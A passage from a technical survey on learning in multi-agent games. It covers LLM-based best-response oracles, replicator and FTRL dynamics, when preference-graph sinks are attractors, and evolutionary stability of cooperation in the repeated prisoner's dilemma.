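Outside small games, developers rarely have an exact oracle. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains that regret can be computed exactly only in small discrete games and must otherwise be estimated by training best responses. Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can only be too low, because a true best response gains at least as much as a trained one. A better policy may therefore exist even when training finds none.

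Since 2025, several groups have used language models to propose best responses. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model on survey answers from one country and had the models negotiate over contested social questions. A policy in this game is a written guideline, and an agent's utility depends on how close the guideline is to its original position and to the other side's. Negotiation ends when neither agent proposes a guideline that raises its utility. Zhang and colleagues treat the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but the stopping rule shows only that none of the guidelines the models happened to propose was an improvement. The utility also penalizes proposals that resemble the agent's earlier ones. This reduces repetition, but a negotiation can then end because an agent has run out of new things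 to propose.

Other systems run for a fixed number of rounds. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses eight. One player's programs solve problems such as packing bins or planning delivery routes, and the other's generate difficult cases. A language model writes both kinds of program and improves them through a limited evolutionary search. Ke and colleagues use the programs this search finds to estimate how much either player could still gain. A low estimate means that more searching of the same kind would probably achieve little, but a better search might still find a weakness.

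Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write game-playing programs over 20 rounds. They tested the final mixtures of these programs in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 other programs, most of them from past competitions. When an evolutionary search was used to improve each program, the mixture lost by an average of 25 points to the opponent it did worst against, compared with 423 points for a standard PSRO agent trained by reinforcement learning. When the prompt left out the opponents, the worst loss was 614 points.

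The equilibrium mixture often put nearly all its weight on the newest program. If the prompt included only programs with enough weight, it might therefore contain a single opponent, and the model might write a response that worked only against that one. This problem is a practical consequence of training against one mixture at a time. Including the five highest-weighted programs in the prompt generally gave better results.

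Hennes and colleagues call their measure exploitability within a population, because it covers only a fixed list of opponents. In repeated Leduc poker, the list contained a near-equilibrium player and two very simple ones. The evolutionary version's worst result was an average loss of 4.4, against the near-equilibrium player. But an equilibrium player is a weak test, because it does not adapt to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium player, which plays at random, but loses every throw to an opponent that always plays paper. The poker result therefore does not show how much a specially trained opponent could win.

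Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by using the language model to rewrite the meta-solver and an exact algorithm to compute the best responses. They also calculated every payoff exactly, so the final exploitability measures exactly how much the players could still gain on average. They developed the solvers on four small games and tested them on 14 more. The model's best solver was competitive with those designed by people, but it included complicated rules that suited the four training games. A simpler version that kept only its main idea generalised better to new games.

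## Which sets learning systems settle into, 1995 to 2026

PSRO adds policies one at a time and computes a new mixture after each addition. Many other learning systems have a fixed list of policies and gradually change how often they use each one based on its payoff. These systems never solve for an equilibrium, so where play ends up depends on the learning rule.

### Two models of learning

In the replicator dynamic, which comes from evolutionary biology, a policy becomes more common when it earns more than its player's current average. If player i uses policy s with probability xₛ, this probability changes at the rate

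dxₛ/dt = xₛ × [uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

If one policy earns 1 more than another for one unit of time, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A policy that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) is a larger family of rules that includes the replicator dynamic. Each player does the following continuously:

1. It keeps a score for each policy, which is the total payoff that policy would have earned so far against the others' actual play.
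2. It chooses the mixture x with the highest value of (expected score) − h(x), where h is a penalty for concentrating on few policies.

If h is the negative of the mixture's entropy, the result is the replicator dynamic, and its step-by-step version is the multiplicative weights algorithm. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, a player stops using a policy once that policy's score is at least 1 below the highest score. Penalties like the first, which always keep every policy in use, are called steep.

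FTRL is popular because it guarantees low regret. Regret is the total payoff of the best single policy in hindsight minus the player's actual total. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, cite a bound on regret in continuous time. The bound equals the difference between the largest and smallest values of h. For the replicator dynamic with three policies, it is log 3, so a player falls at most about 1.1 payoff units behind the best single policy, however long it plays.

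A set of mixed joint policies is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close, and attracting if play that starts nearby converges to it. An attractor has both properties and contains no smaller set that has them.

### Learning that cycles for ever

Players can have low regret without their play converging. In 1964 Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the other's average past play, and found a game in which it never settles. Many researchers had expected this kind of learning to justify Nash equilibrium.

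In the version of Shapley's game used earlier to compare sinks with CURB sets, fictitious play that starts near the six-profile cycle follows the cycle forever. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* explains that the time spent at each profile grows geometrically with each lap.

The payoffs make each stay at a joint policy longer than the last. Suppose the row player is using row 1 and the column player has just moved from column 1 to column 2. While column 1 was in use, row 2's score fell behind row 1's by 4 per unit of time, and now it catches up by only 1 per unit of time. The row player therefore keeps using row 1 for much longer than the previous stay lasted. In the long run, each stay lasts about 4.7 times as long as the one before, so the stays become about 10,000 times longer over one lap of six. A developer who watched for a fixed period would probably see a single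 joint policy in constant use and could easily conclude that learning had converged.

The replicator dynamic approaches the same cycle, slowing down near each profile for longer each time. The players do better on the cycle, where their payoffs add up to 1, than at the game's only Nash equilibrium, the even mix, where they add up to −4/3. In 2011, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found the same advantage in a three-player game that J. S. Jordan had introduced in 1993. Depending on the payoffs, players could earn arbitrarily more on that game's six-profile cycle than at its Nash equilibrium.

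It might seem that a better learning rule would avoid the problem. The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, rules this out for every rule that meets two assumptions:

- The rule is deterministic, and the current mixed profile alone determines the next one, in discrete or continuous time.
- The next profile varies continuously with the current one.

By the theorem, in some games no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. Convergence here means that play can keep returning only to equilibria, even if every step may contain a tiny error. The result holds even for rules that use full knowledge of everyone's payoffs.

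The proof uses a game by Kohlberg and Mertens whose equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. If all play converged to the loop in this sense, the rule would continuously shrink the space of mixed profiles to the loop, which is topologically impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

A loop of equilibria requires exact ties in a game's payoffs, so a small change to the payoffs would break the loop. But Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria that covers a set of payoff tables with positive volume, and this version does not depend on exact ties. The theorem does not cover learning rules that randomise or remember earlier rounds, such as the finite-memory models of Young and Hurkens.

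### Product sets

Learning may never reach an equilibrium, but it can stay within a small set of joint policies if that set is closed under better replies. Such a set is called a club set, and any player who leaves it while the others stay lowers its own payoff. For a product set, this means every policy outside earns strictly less than every policy inside, against each combination of the others' policies in the set. A CURB set only has to contain the best responses to those combinations, so every club product set is CURB, but not every CURB set is club.

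Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull proved in 1995 that the span of a club product set is stable and attracting under the replicator dynamic. The span consists of all mixed profiles that use only joint policies in the set. Victor Boone and Panayotis Mertikopoulos extended the result to step-by-step FTRL in 2023 and also proved the converse, that a product set whose span is stable and attracting must be a club set. In 2025 Pierre-Louis Cauvin, Davide Legacci and Mertikopoulos proved the equivalence for learners whose payoffs and updates are subject to continual random shocks.

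Abbadi and colleagues report that an earlier proof for step-by-step FTRL, apparently the 2023 one, has a gap because its measure of distance from the set does not always identify the profiles near it. For continuous time, the 2025 paper closed the gap for steep penalties, and Abbadi and colleagues closed it for both steep and non-steep ones.

The main argument is short:

1. Against any mixture inside a club product set, each outside policy earns less than each inside policy by at least some margin δ > 0.
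2. Payoffs vary continuously, so most of this margin remains if the others use outside policies only rarely.
3. The scores of outside policies therefore fall steadily behind, and each player uses them less and less. This preserves the margin for everyone else.

For the converse, suppose one player would gain by leaving the set from some joint policy in it. We can give the other players' current policies such large initial score leads that those players barely change for a long time. Meanwhile, the first player's better policy outside the set gains score at a constant rate until the player adopts it. Play can therefore leave the set no matter how close to it the players start. Abbadi and colleagues assume the game has no ties when they combine the two directions for FTRL.

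The argument also gives the speed of convergence. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability of an outside policy shrinks roughly like e^(−δt) or faster. Under the squared penalty, it reaches zero in finite time. Boone and Mertikopoulos gave matching rates for step-by-step learning: convergence is geometric for multiplicative weights and takes a finite number of steps for the squared penalty. Both rates hold even if players observe only the payoffs they receive.

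In the three-policy game, {C} × {c} and {A,B} × {a,b} are both club sets. Near the second block, C earns at least about 1 less than either A or B, so under the squared penalty the row player drops C after roughly one unit of time. Inside the block, the replicator dynamic circles the even mix without getting closer or further away, as in matching pennies, so the attractor is the whole block and not the even mix. With random shocks, the circles tend to widen towards the edges of the block because, as Cauvin and colleagues show, noise repeatedly brings each player arbitrarily close to a pure policy. The equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is not an attractor, because under FTRL no set of profiles in which everyone uses every policy is both stable and attracting.

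The tie game has no club set smaller than the whole game. Its row player always earns the same from T and B, so it never changes its probability x of playing T. The column player learns to play L if x is above 1/2 and R if x is below 1/2. Play that starts with every policy in use always converges to the line of equilibria, but the starting value of x determines which point it reaches. A single point such as (T,L) is stable but not attracting.

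Adding the safe policy D, which earns the row player 0.5 against a and b, shows why stability needs closure under all better replies. The block {A,B} × {a,b} is still CURB, but it is no longer a club set, because D earns more than A against b. Suppose play starts near (A,b), with D at 1 per cent and B at one in a trillion. B is the best response to b, but it is so rare at first that D takes over before it and remains the main policy for several units of time. D eventually disappears, because an even mix of A and B earns 1 against a or b. Play leaves the block and then returns, so the block is attracting but not stable. The attractor is the larger block that includes D. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a similar example and suggest that a weaker notion of convergence could make sharper predictions.

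The results are most favourable in games where single-player improvements can always lead to a pure equilibrium. Abbadi and colleagues show that if such a game has no ties, its attractors under steep FTRL are exactly its strict equilibria. They cite a result that, among games with many players and few actions per player, nearly all that have a pure equilibrium also have this improvement property.

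### From sinks to attractors

Many sinks are not product sets. In Shapley's game, for example, the sink's span consists of the six edges that join neighbouring profiles on the cycle. On each edge, one player mixes two policies and the other uses one.

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras argued in 2019 that the outcome of a game should be wherever learning leads, and they proposed sinks as stand-ins for the attractors of the replicator dynamic. This substitution would be useful because an algorithm can find the sinks of a payoff table quickly, while the replicator dynamic can be chaotic. At the time, nobody had proved that the dynamic has finitely many attractors.

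Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames showed in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink of the preference graph. Their proof uses two properties of the dynamic. First, it preserves volume under a suitable measure, so it cannot shrink a region of fully mixed profiles onto a smaller attractor among them. The same holds when some players have dropped some policies, so every attractor includes at least one pure profile. Second, when one player mixes between two policies and the others play pure ones, play moves towards the better policy for that player. An attractor that contains a pure profile must therefore contain every profile reachable from it along the graph's arrows, including those in a sink.

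Biggar and Shames also conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor and, more strongly, that the attractors are exactly the spans of the sinks. Both conjectures were known to hold for potential games, and Biggar and Shames proved them for two-player zero-sum games in 2024.

### Local sources

Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted both conjectures in 2025. The conjectures fail because each arrow in the preference graph represents a change in one player's policy, while learning agents all adjust their policies at once.

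Suppose two agents can each stay or move, and both get 1 if exactly one of them moves and 0 otherwise:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Move | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose also that this table is part of a larger game with a sink that contains every profile here except (Move, Move). No arrow leads from the sink to (Move, Move), because an agent that follows the other's move lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. But if both agents start near Stay and move with the same small probability w, the replicator dynamic gives

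dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w).

So w rises to 1/2, where both agents move a quarter of the time. Any attractor that contains (Stay, Stay) must also contain this mixed profile, which lies outside the sink's span, so the stronger conjecture is false.

A local source, such as (Stay, Stay), is a mixed profile in a sink's span that repels play within some smaller game that the span does not fully contain. In that smaller game, each player is indifferent between the policies it uses and would gain by switching to any policy it does not use. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if a sink has a local source, its span is not an attractor.

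With three players, a local source can connect two sinks. Suppose each of three agents gets 1 if an odd number of them move and 0 otherwise. Once one agent has moved, no agent can gain by changing its policy, so no sequence of improvements leads from "nobody moves" to "everybody moves". But if all three move with the same probability w, the replicator dynamic gives

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative. Play approaches w = 1/2 from below, and any tiny push past that point takes it to w = 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou add further policies so that "nobody moves" and "everybody moves" belong to different sinks. Any attractor that contains the first sink must then contain the second, which refutes the weaker conjecture.

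Two-player games need a longer construction, because a path of improvements always leads from a profile that both players want to leave to one that neither wants to leave. Biggar and Papadimitriou therefore combine several small games, so that learning moves from one sink to the other through a chain of mixed profiles.

### A test for two-player games

Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition that prevents such escapes. They look at every two-by-two part of the game in which exactly three of the four profiles belong to the sink, and call it a cavity. Let w be the profile diagonally opposite the missing one. The cavity is pseudoconvex if, at w,

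(row player's gain from switching rows) + (column player's gain from switching columns) ≤ 0.

If every cavity of a sink is pseudoconvex, the sink's span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. In the game with Stay and Move, w is (Stay, Stay). Each agent gains 1 by moving, so their gains sum to 2 and the test fails.

The same sum explains why the condition works. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability that the players use a particular joint policy grows at a rate equal to the sum of what each would gain by switching to its own part of that policy. Near w, the missing profile therefore becomes more common if this sum is positive and less common if it is negative. The proof shows that the total probability of all profiles in the sink rises whenever play is close to the sink's span.

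An algorithm can check every cavity in polynomial time. A sink that is a product set passes because it has no cavities. The sinks of two-player zero-sum games also pass, as does the sink in Shapley's game. At each of the six profiles in Shapley's sink, one player would gain 1 by moving forward along the cycle and the other would lose 1 by moving back, so each sum is 0.

That balance is lost if the row player wins 2 instead of 1 in Shapley's game, because three of the six cavities then have a sum of 1 and fail the test. The preference graph does not change, so failing the test leaves open whether the cycle remains an attractor.

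### Cycles with no exits

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* proves that if a sink is a single cycle, so that exactly one arrow leaves each of its profiles, it defines an attractor of the replicator dynamic whatever the sizes of the gains. The theorem holds for any number of players and covers Jordan's game, where earlier proofs needed special payoffs.

A cycle of four profiles involves two players with two policies each, so its span is the whole block. In the three-policy game, play circles inside such a block and its time average converges to the even mix. For longer cycles, learning that starts nearby instead converges to the edges of the cycle itself, and the time spent at each profile grows with each lap.

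The same work gives a test for any repeating sequence of joint policies, including those that arrows lead out of. While every player keeps to one policy, the scores change at constant rates, so a matrix maps the scores at one switch to the scores at the next. The product of these matrices over a lap maps the scores at the start of the lap to those at the end. For the sequence to be stable, this product must have a real eigenvalue that is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others. Starting from the scores in its eigenvector, the players must also switch in the right order, with a positive stay at each profile. For the version of Shapley's game above, this eigenvalue is about 10,000, which is the factor by which the stays lengthen in one lap.

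A sequence is stable under best-response learning, a continuous form of fictitious play, exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, because the replicator dynamic puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring policy once score differences are large. Testing whether a sequence is stable takes polynomial time in its length, but nobody has shown how hard it is to find a stable sequence.

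### Which sink a run reaches

If a game has several sinks, an analyst may want to know how likely play is to end in each. In the three-policy game, if each player is equally likely to move first, the four joint policies outside the sinks lead to each sink half the time. If a run is equally likely to start at any of the nine joint policies, it ends in the cycle with probability 2/3 and at (C,c) with probability 1/3.

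Rashida Hakim and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 for a noisy replicator dynamic. They proved that, if play starts at pure profiles with known probabilities, an algorithm can compute the distribution over sinks in time almost linear in the size of the graph. For mixed starting points, such as a uniform draw from all mixed profiles, they estimated the distribution by simulating many runs.

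Unlike α-Rank's scores, this distribution depends on where play begins, so it is probably more relevant to systems that operators will replace before a rare mistake moves play from one sink to another.

### Same preferences, different outcomes

The theorems on product sets and cycles depend only on the directions of the arrows. Abbadi and colleagues give a three-player example in which payoff sizes also matter. Player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom.

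As long as player 3 chooses top, players 1 and 2 play a form of matching pennies. Player 3 earns these amounts:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Front, left | 0 | 10 |
| Front, right | 0 | 0 |
| Back, left | 1 | 0 |
| Back, right | 1 | 0 |

When player 3 chooses bottom, player 2 always prefers right, and player 1 prefers front against left and back against right. All three players would therefore want to leave (back, left, bottom), so none gains by moving there. The other seven profiles form the game's only sink.

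Learning can nevertheless leave the span of this sink. When players 1 and 2 mix evenly, player 3 expects 0.5 from top and 2.5 from bottom, so it moves towards bottom while the others are still near the even mix. Players 1 and 2 then play back and left together about a quarter of the time, so (back, left, bottom) occurs with positive probability. In the preference graph, player 3 gains by moving to bottom only at (front, left), but a learner responds to the average of everything the others do. Abbadi and colleagues prove that play leaves the span under every FTRL rule they consider, however close to the span it starts.

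They also give a payoff condition that restores stability. A set H is resilient to aggregate deviations if, for every joint policy β in H and every joint policy α outside it,

Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)] ≤ 0.

Each term is what player i would gain at β by switching alone to its part of α. For two players, pseudoconvexity requires this inequality only at cavities. Resilience applies to any number of players and any set of joint policies. Checking it takes time proportional to the number of players times the number of pairs (β, α).

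If a club set is resilient, its span is stable and attracting under the replicator dynamic. If all the inequalities are strict, the same holds for steep FTRL rules under mild smoothness conditions. Both club sets in the three-policy game satisfy the strict version. The condition is not necessary, because Shapley's game fails it when the row player wins 2, but the cycle is still an attractor.

In the three-player game, the condition fails at (front, left, top). There, player 1 would lose 1 by switching to back, player 2 already plays left, and player 3 would gain 10 by switching to bottom, for a total of 9. If we cut player 3's payoff of 10 to 1, this total becomes 0 and the condition holds throughout the set. Every arrow still points the same way, but under the replicator dynamic, play that starts near the sink's span now converges to that span.

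Someone who designs rewards for several learning agents has to turn a ranking of outcomes into numbers. Even if the ranking is correct, two sets of numbers that give every player the same preferences between its options can lead learning to different parts of the strategy space. Abbadi and colleagues simulate four games that share a preference graph and differ in a single payoff, and find that play converges to different parts of the space. If the intended outcome is a product set that is closed under better replies, or a cycle with no exits, the designer only needs to check the order of the payoffs. For other sets, the designer should also check the sizes of the payoffs, for example with the resilience test.

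No known condition identifies exactly which sinks are attractors. Biggar and Papadimitriou conjecture that whenever a sink's span is not an attractor, the sink has a local source. The three-player game has no pure local source, which rules out a stronger form of the conjecture. But the profile in which player 3 chooses top and the others mix evenly is a mixed local source, so the game does not refute the original conjecture, which was still open in August 2026. Even a proof might not give a practical test, because finding local sources can be very hard.

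## Policies that act over many steps, 1987 to 2026

Some of the results on learning assume that the game has no ties in payoffs. This assumption usually fails for policies that act over many steps, because two policies earn the same payoff if they differ only in situations that never come up.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, as it would if play continued after each round with probability 0.9. Three simple policies are always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The row player's total payoffs are:

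| | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Two players who cooperate in every round each get 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.

"Always cooperate" and tit for tat earn the same score against tit for tat because no defection ever occurs. Many other policies tie with them. A deterministic policy that remembers only the previous round specifies a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of that round, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such policies. Eight of them cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. All eight earn 30 against tit for tat, whatever they would do after a defection.

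### Whether cooperation is stable

Mutual tit for tat is an equilibrium, but not a strict one. A CURB set must contain every best response to the strategies in it, so if it contains tit for tat for one player, it must contain always cooperate for the other. It must then also contain always defect, which earns 50 against always cooperate. Always defect is the only best response to itself, so mutual defection is a strict equilibrium and the only minimal CURB set. For large α, α-Rank also gives nearly all the score to mutual defection, because a player can drift from tit for tat to always cooperate without losing payoff, while a player that leaves mutual defection loses payoff.

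A prep set needs to contain only one best response to each belief, so tit for tat against itself is a minimal prep set, and so is mutual defection. If operators change policy only for a gain, two tit-for-tat agents will keep cooperating. But an operator that retrains or simplifies its agent might remove the retaliation without noticing, since the agent would still earn 30. The other operator wouldn't notice from the record of play either, because both agents would cooperate before and after the change.

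Retaliation can become somewhat less likely without making it better to defect from the start. Suppose the opponent uses always cooperate with probability c and tit for tat otherwise. Always defect earns 14 + 36c and tit for tat earns 30, so always defect earns more only if c is above 4/9.

A policy that first tests the opponent needs a much smaller c to beat tit for tat. It defects once, then cooperates in the second round while observing the opponent's response. If the opponent retaliates, the tester cooperates from then on and earns 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. If the opponent does not retaliate, the tester defects from the third round on and earns 5 + 2.7 + 40.5 = 48.2. Testing therefore beats tit for tat when c is above about 4 per cent. An analyst who wants to know whether two agents' cooperation will last should test how each responds to a defection.

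The CURB result also depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose we add suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Against always defect, it earns 10, the same as always defect, so mutual defection is no longer a strict equilibrium. The best response to suspicious tit for tat is always cooperate, which earns 27, and the best response to always cooperate is always defect. Tit for tat is the best response to some mixtures of always defect and suspicious tit for tat. The only CURB set is now the whole game, so CURB no longer selects defection over cooperation.

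### Invasion through neutral variants

Biologists encountered the same ties when they studied how cooperation could evolve. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if every rare mutant T either earns less than S against S, or earns the same as S against S but less than S against T. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve, partly because strategies such as tit for tat seemed to meet this condition.

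In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued for the claim in the title. One reason is that a strategy's response can be changed in a situation that never arises when the strategy plays itself. The altered strategy earns the same as the original against both versions, so selection cannot remove it. Tit for tat is only neutrally stable, which means that no rare mutant does better than it.

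A neutral mutant can still let in another mutant that could not have invaded alone. In a large population that plays tit for tat, players who always cooperate can spread by chance, and once they exceed 4/9 of the population, a player who always defects earns more than either type. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proved that such a path leads out of every equilibrium if individual and collective interests conflict and the game is likely enough to continue.

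This includes defection. Suspicious tit for tat can drift into a population of defectors. Once suspicious tit for tat makes up more than about 10 per cent of the population, a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent does better than always defect. The mutant earns 27 against suspicious tit for tat and loses only 1.9 against each defector.

Since neutral variants are unavoidable, it seems natural to require a set of strategies to be stable, rather than a single strategy. An evolutionarily stable set is a closed set of strategies in which every member x earns at least as much against any nearby mixture y as y does against itself, and strictly more if y is outside the set. The population may drift within such a set, but selection brings it back if it leaves.

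Tit for tat still does not belong to any evolutionarily stable set. Any such set that contained it would also have to contain its neutral mixtures with always cooperate, in which always cooperate has a share of up to 4/9. At that share, a defector earns 30 against the population, as everyone else does. Against another defector, it earns 10, while the rest of the population earns an average of only 5. Defectors can therefore spread, so the set is not evolutionarily stable. In the three-policy table above, mutual defection is the only evolutionarily stable set. García and van Veelen (2018) report in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* that no strategy survives indirect invasion if all policies are available.

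They also simulated the process with 512 individuals, each of which had a finite automaton as its policy. The automaton's current state determines its move, and its next state depends on the opponent's move. In each generation, random pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.75. Individuals reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, and mutations could add states without limit. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly.

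Earlier simulations had also produced cycles, but many ran too briefly to show whether cooperation would last. Axelrod's 1987 simulation, for example, ran for at most 150 generations with 20 individuals. García and van Veelen conclude that how mutation explores new policies probably affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the policies are. The example above suggests that this is partly because small numbers of defectors, appearing regularly, can preserve retaliation that would otherwise be lost to drift. Defectors that appear while "always cooperate" is still rare reduce its share, because it earns 0 against them and "tit for tat" earns 9.

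### Mistakes and the cost of complexity

These results assume that players carry out their policies perfectly. Boyd qualified his own conclusion in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. If every move has some chance of going wrong, every situation arises sometimes, so previously hidden differences between policies affect payoffs. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history.

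Tit for tat fails this test. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. The player who is about to retaliate would earn about 26.3 from then on by retaliating, but 30 by forgiving the mistake. Always defect passes, and so does a grim policy that cooperates in the first round and after mutual cooperation but otherwise defects, as long as mistakes are rare. Cooperation under grim is fragile, though, because a single mistake ends it. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, about one interaction in six contains a mistake.

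Win-stay, lose-shift recovers better because it repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0, so two such players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. But it is not an equilibrium with the payoffs used here. A player who departs from it once by defecting earns 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 over the two rounds before cooperation resumes, while cooperating earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7.

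*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) reports that when players move at the same time, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost and errors are rare. If they take turns, as agents do in a conversation, every stable cooperative policy with one round of memory has to randomise after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable. In simulations, cooperation was often lower than with simultaneous moves, but by less than this result might suggest.

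Ties also disappear if more complicated policies receive slightly lower payoffs. Tit for tat needs two internal states and always cooperate needs one, so always cooperate earns slightly more against tit for tat than tit for tat earns against itself. Always defect also needs just one state, so no neutral variant can enter a population of defectors. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) studies small reductions of this kind in games with discounting and finds only one evolutionarily stable strategy, which must therefore be always defect.

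Other models favour cooperation. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1990, using players who make rare mistakes, and Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in 1992, using a penalty for complexity, found that only the highest level of cooperation is evolutionarily stable. The disagreement seems to come largely from patience, since their players did not discount the future. Very patient players lose almost nothing by spending a few rounds finding out whether an opponent will cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.9, tit for tat does better than always defect in a population of defectors once its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent.

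### When actions change a shared state

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round offers the same choices and payoffs. In a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953, the players' actions also affect the state they face next. Two delivery robots, for example, may block or clear each other's route. Under a stationary policy, a player's action, or the probability of each action, depends only on the current state. Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists under mild conditions. Tit for tat is not a stationary policy unless the state records the previous moves.

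State transitions can sometimes sustain cooperation without retaliation by the players. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) gives an example in which the game continues only as long as both players cooperate. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. With a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever has a total payoff of 3, while defecting against a cooperator yields 2 and ends the game. Mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium here, even among policies that use the whole history, because no play follows a defection and policies therefore cannot differ in how they would retaliate.

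This cooperation disappears if the game has a known last round, however distant. Both players defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A long test with a fixed number of rounds can therefore be a poor guide to behavior in a deployment with no set end.

Gan and Majumdar also explain that when players follow a coordinator's recommendations, the best correlated equilibrium may require recommendations that depend on past moves, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Their algorithm avoids listing the histories by keeping, for each state, the set of payoff combinations that equilibria starting there could produce. It repeatedly updates each state's set from the sets of the states that could come next, until the sets change very little. The result may leave players with a small incentive to deviate. If no such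 incentive is allowed, even coming within a constant factor of the best equilibrium is NP-hard.

### How much memory a best response needs

Most practical agents can use only a limited part of the history. Zhu and Lin (2026) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that if every opponent remembers at most the last K rounds, some deterministic policy with the same memory is a best response among all policies. The opponents' next moves depend only on the last K rounds and the current state, so the player faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem whose state includes those rounds. Such problems have deterministic solutions.

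They also prove that, for every finite K, there is a Nash equilibrium in which all players use K rounds of memory, although they may have to randomise. No player could gain from a longer memory, so this remains an equilibrium when longer memories become available. Zhu and Lin point out in their full version (2025) that more memory can therefore add equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium without memory, but tit for tat also becomes an equilibrium policy when players can remember one round.

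The result holds when the opponents' policies are known, but it fails if the player knows only the probabilities of several possible opponents, one of which is drawn before play begins. The tester in the repeated prisoner's dilemma faces a small version of this problem, because it has to find out whether its opponent is playing tit for tat or always cooperate, and then remember which. Zhu and Lin show that finding the best response to such a mixture is as hard as a class of planning problems for which no general solution method may exist. This matters for CURB sets, which require best responses to every mixture, and for PSRO, which trains each new policy against a mixture.

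Zhu and Lin also show that in a stochastic game, a population of agents is not always equivalent to one program that randomises, although a mixed strategy can mean either. A program that randomises afresh in each state may give its opponent a different expected payoff than the population would.

### Ranking trained policies

Analysts can avoid some of these difficulties by training a few policies and treating each as one strategy in a meta-game. Koliou and Vouros (2025) did this in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, applying α-Rank to a game in which two agents colour the blocks of a grid. The agents lose points if neighbouring blocks have the same colour or if both choose the same block, and the game reveals hidden blocks at random. They trained agents for 11 styles of play, such as preferring warm colours or blocks with few neighbours, and simulated 5,000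 games for each of the 121 pairs of styles.

For large α, one pair of agents received the whole score. One agent preferred warm colours and blocks with few neighbours, while the other preferred cool colours and blocks with many neighbours. This makes sense because these agents rarely get in each other's way.

Koliou and Vouros contrast this result with Nash equilibrium, but their payoff table does not support the contrast. In the table, the top pair is a strict equilibrium, and the pair they identify as an equilibrium is not one, because one agent could raise its payoff from 3.15 to 3.22.

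The top pair's position is also uncertain. Its agents would lose only 0.01 and 0.02 by switching to their next-best styles. If the players exchange styles, the payoff of the agent that prefers warm colours changes from 3.17 to 3.15. The two players appear to be interchangeable, so this difference is probably sampling error. If the payoff were 3.17 in both cases, the reversed pair would also be a strict equilibrium and would probably have the same score. On two other grids, different pairs ranked first.

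### What learners can guarantee without converging

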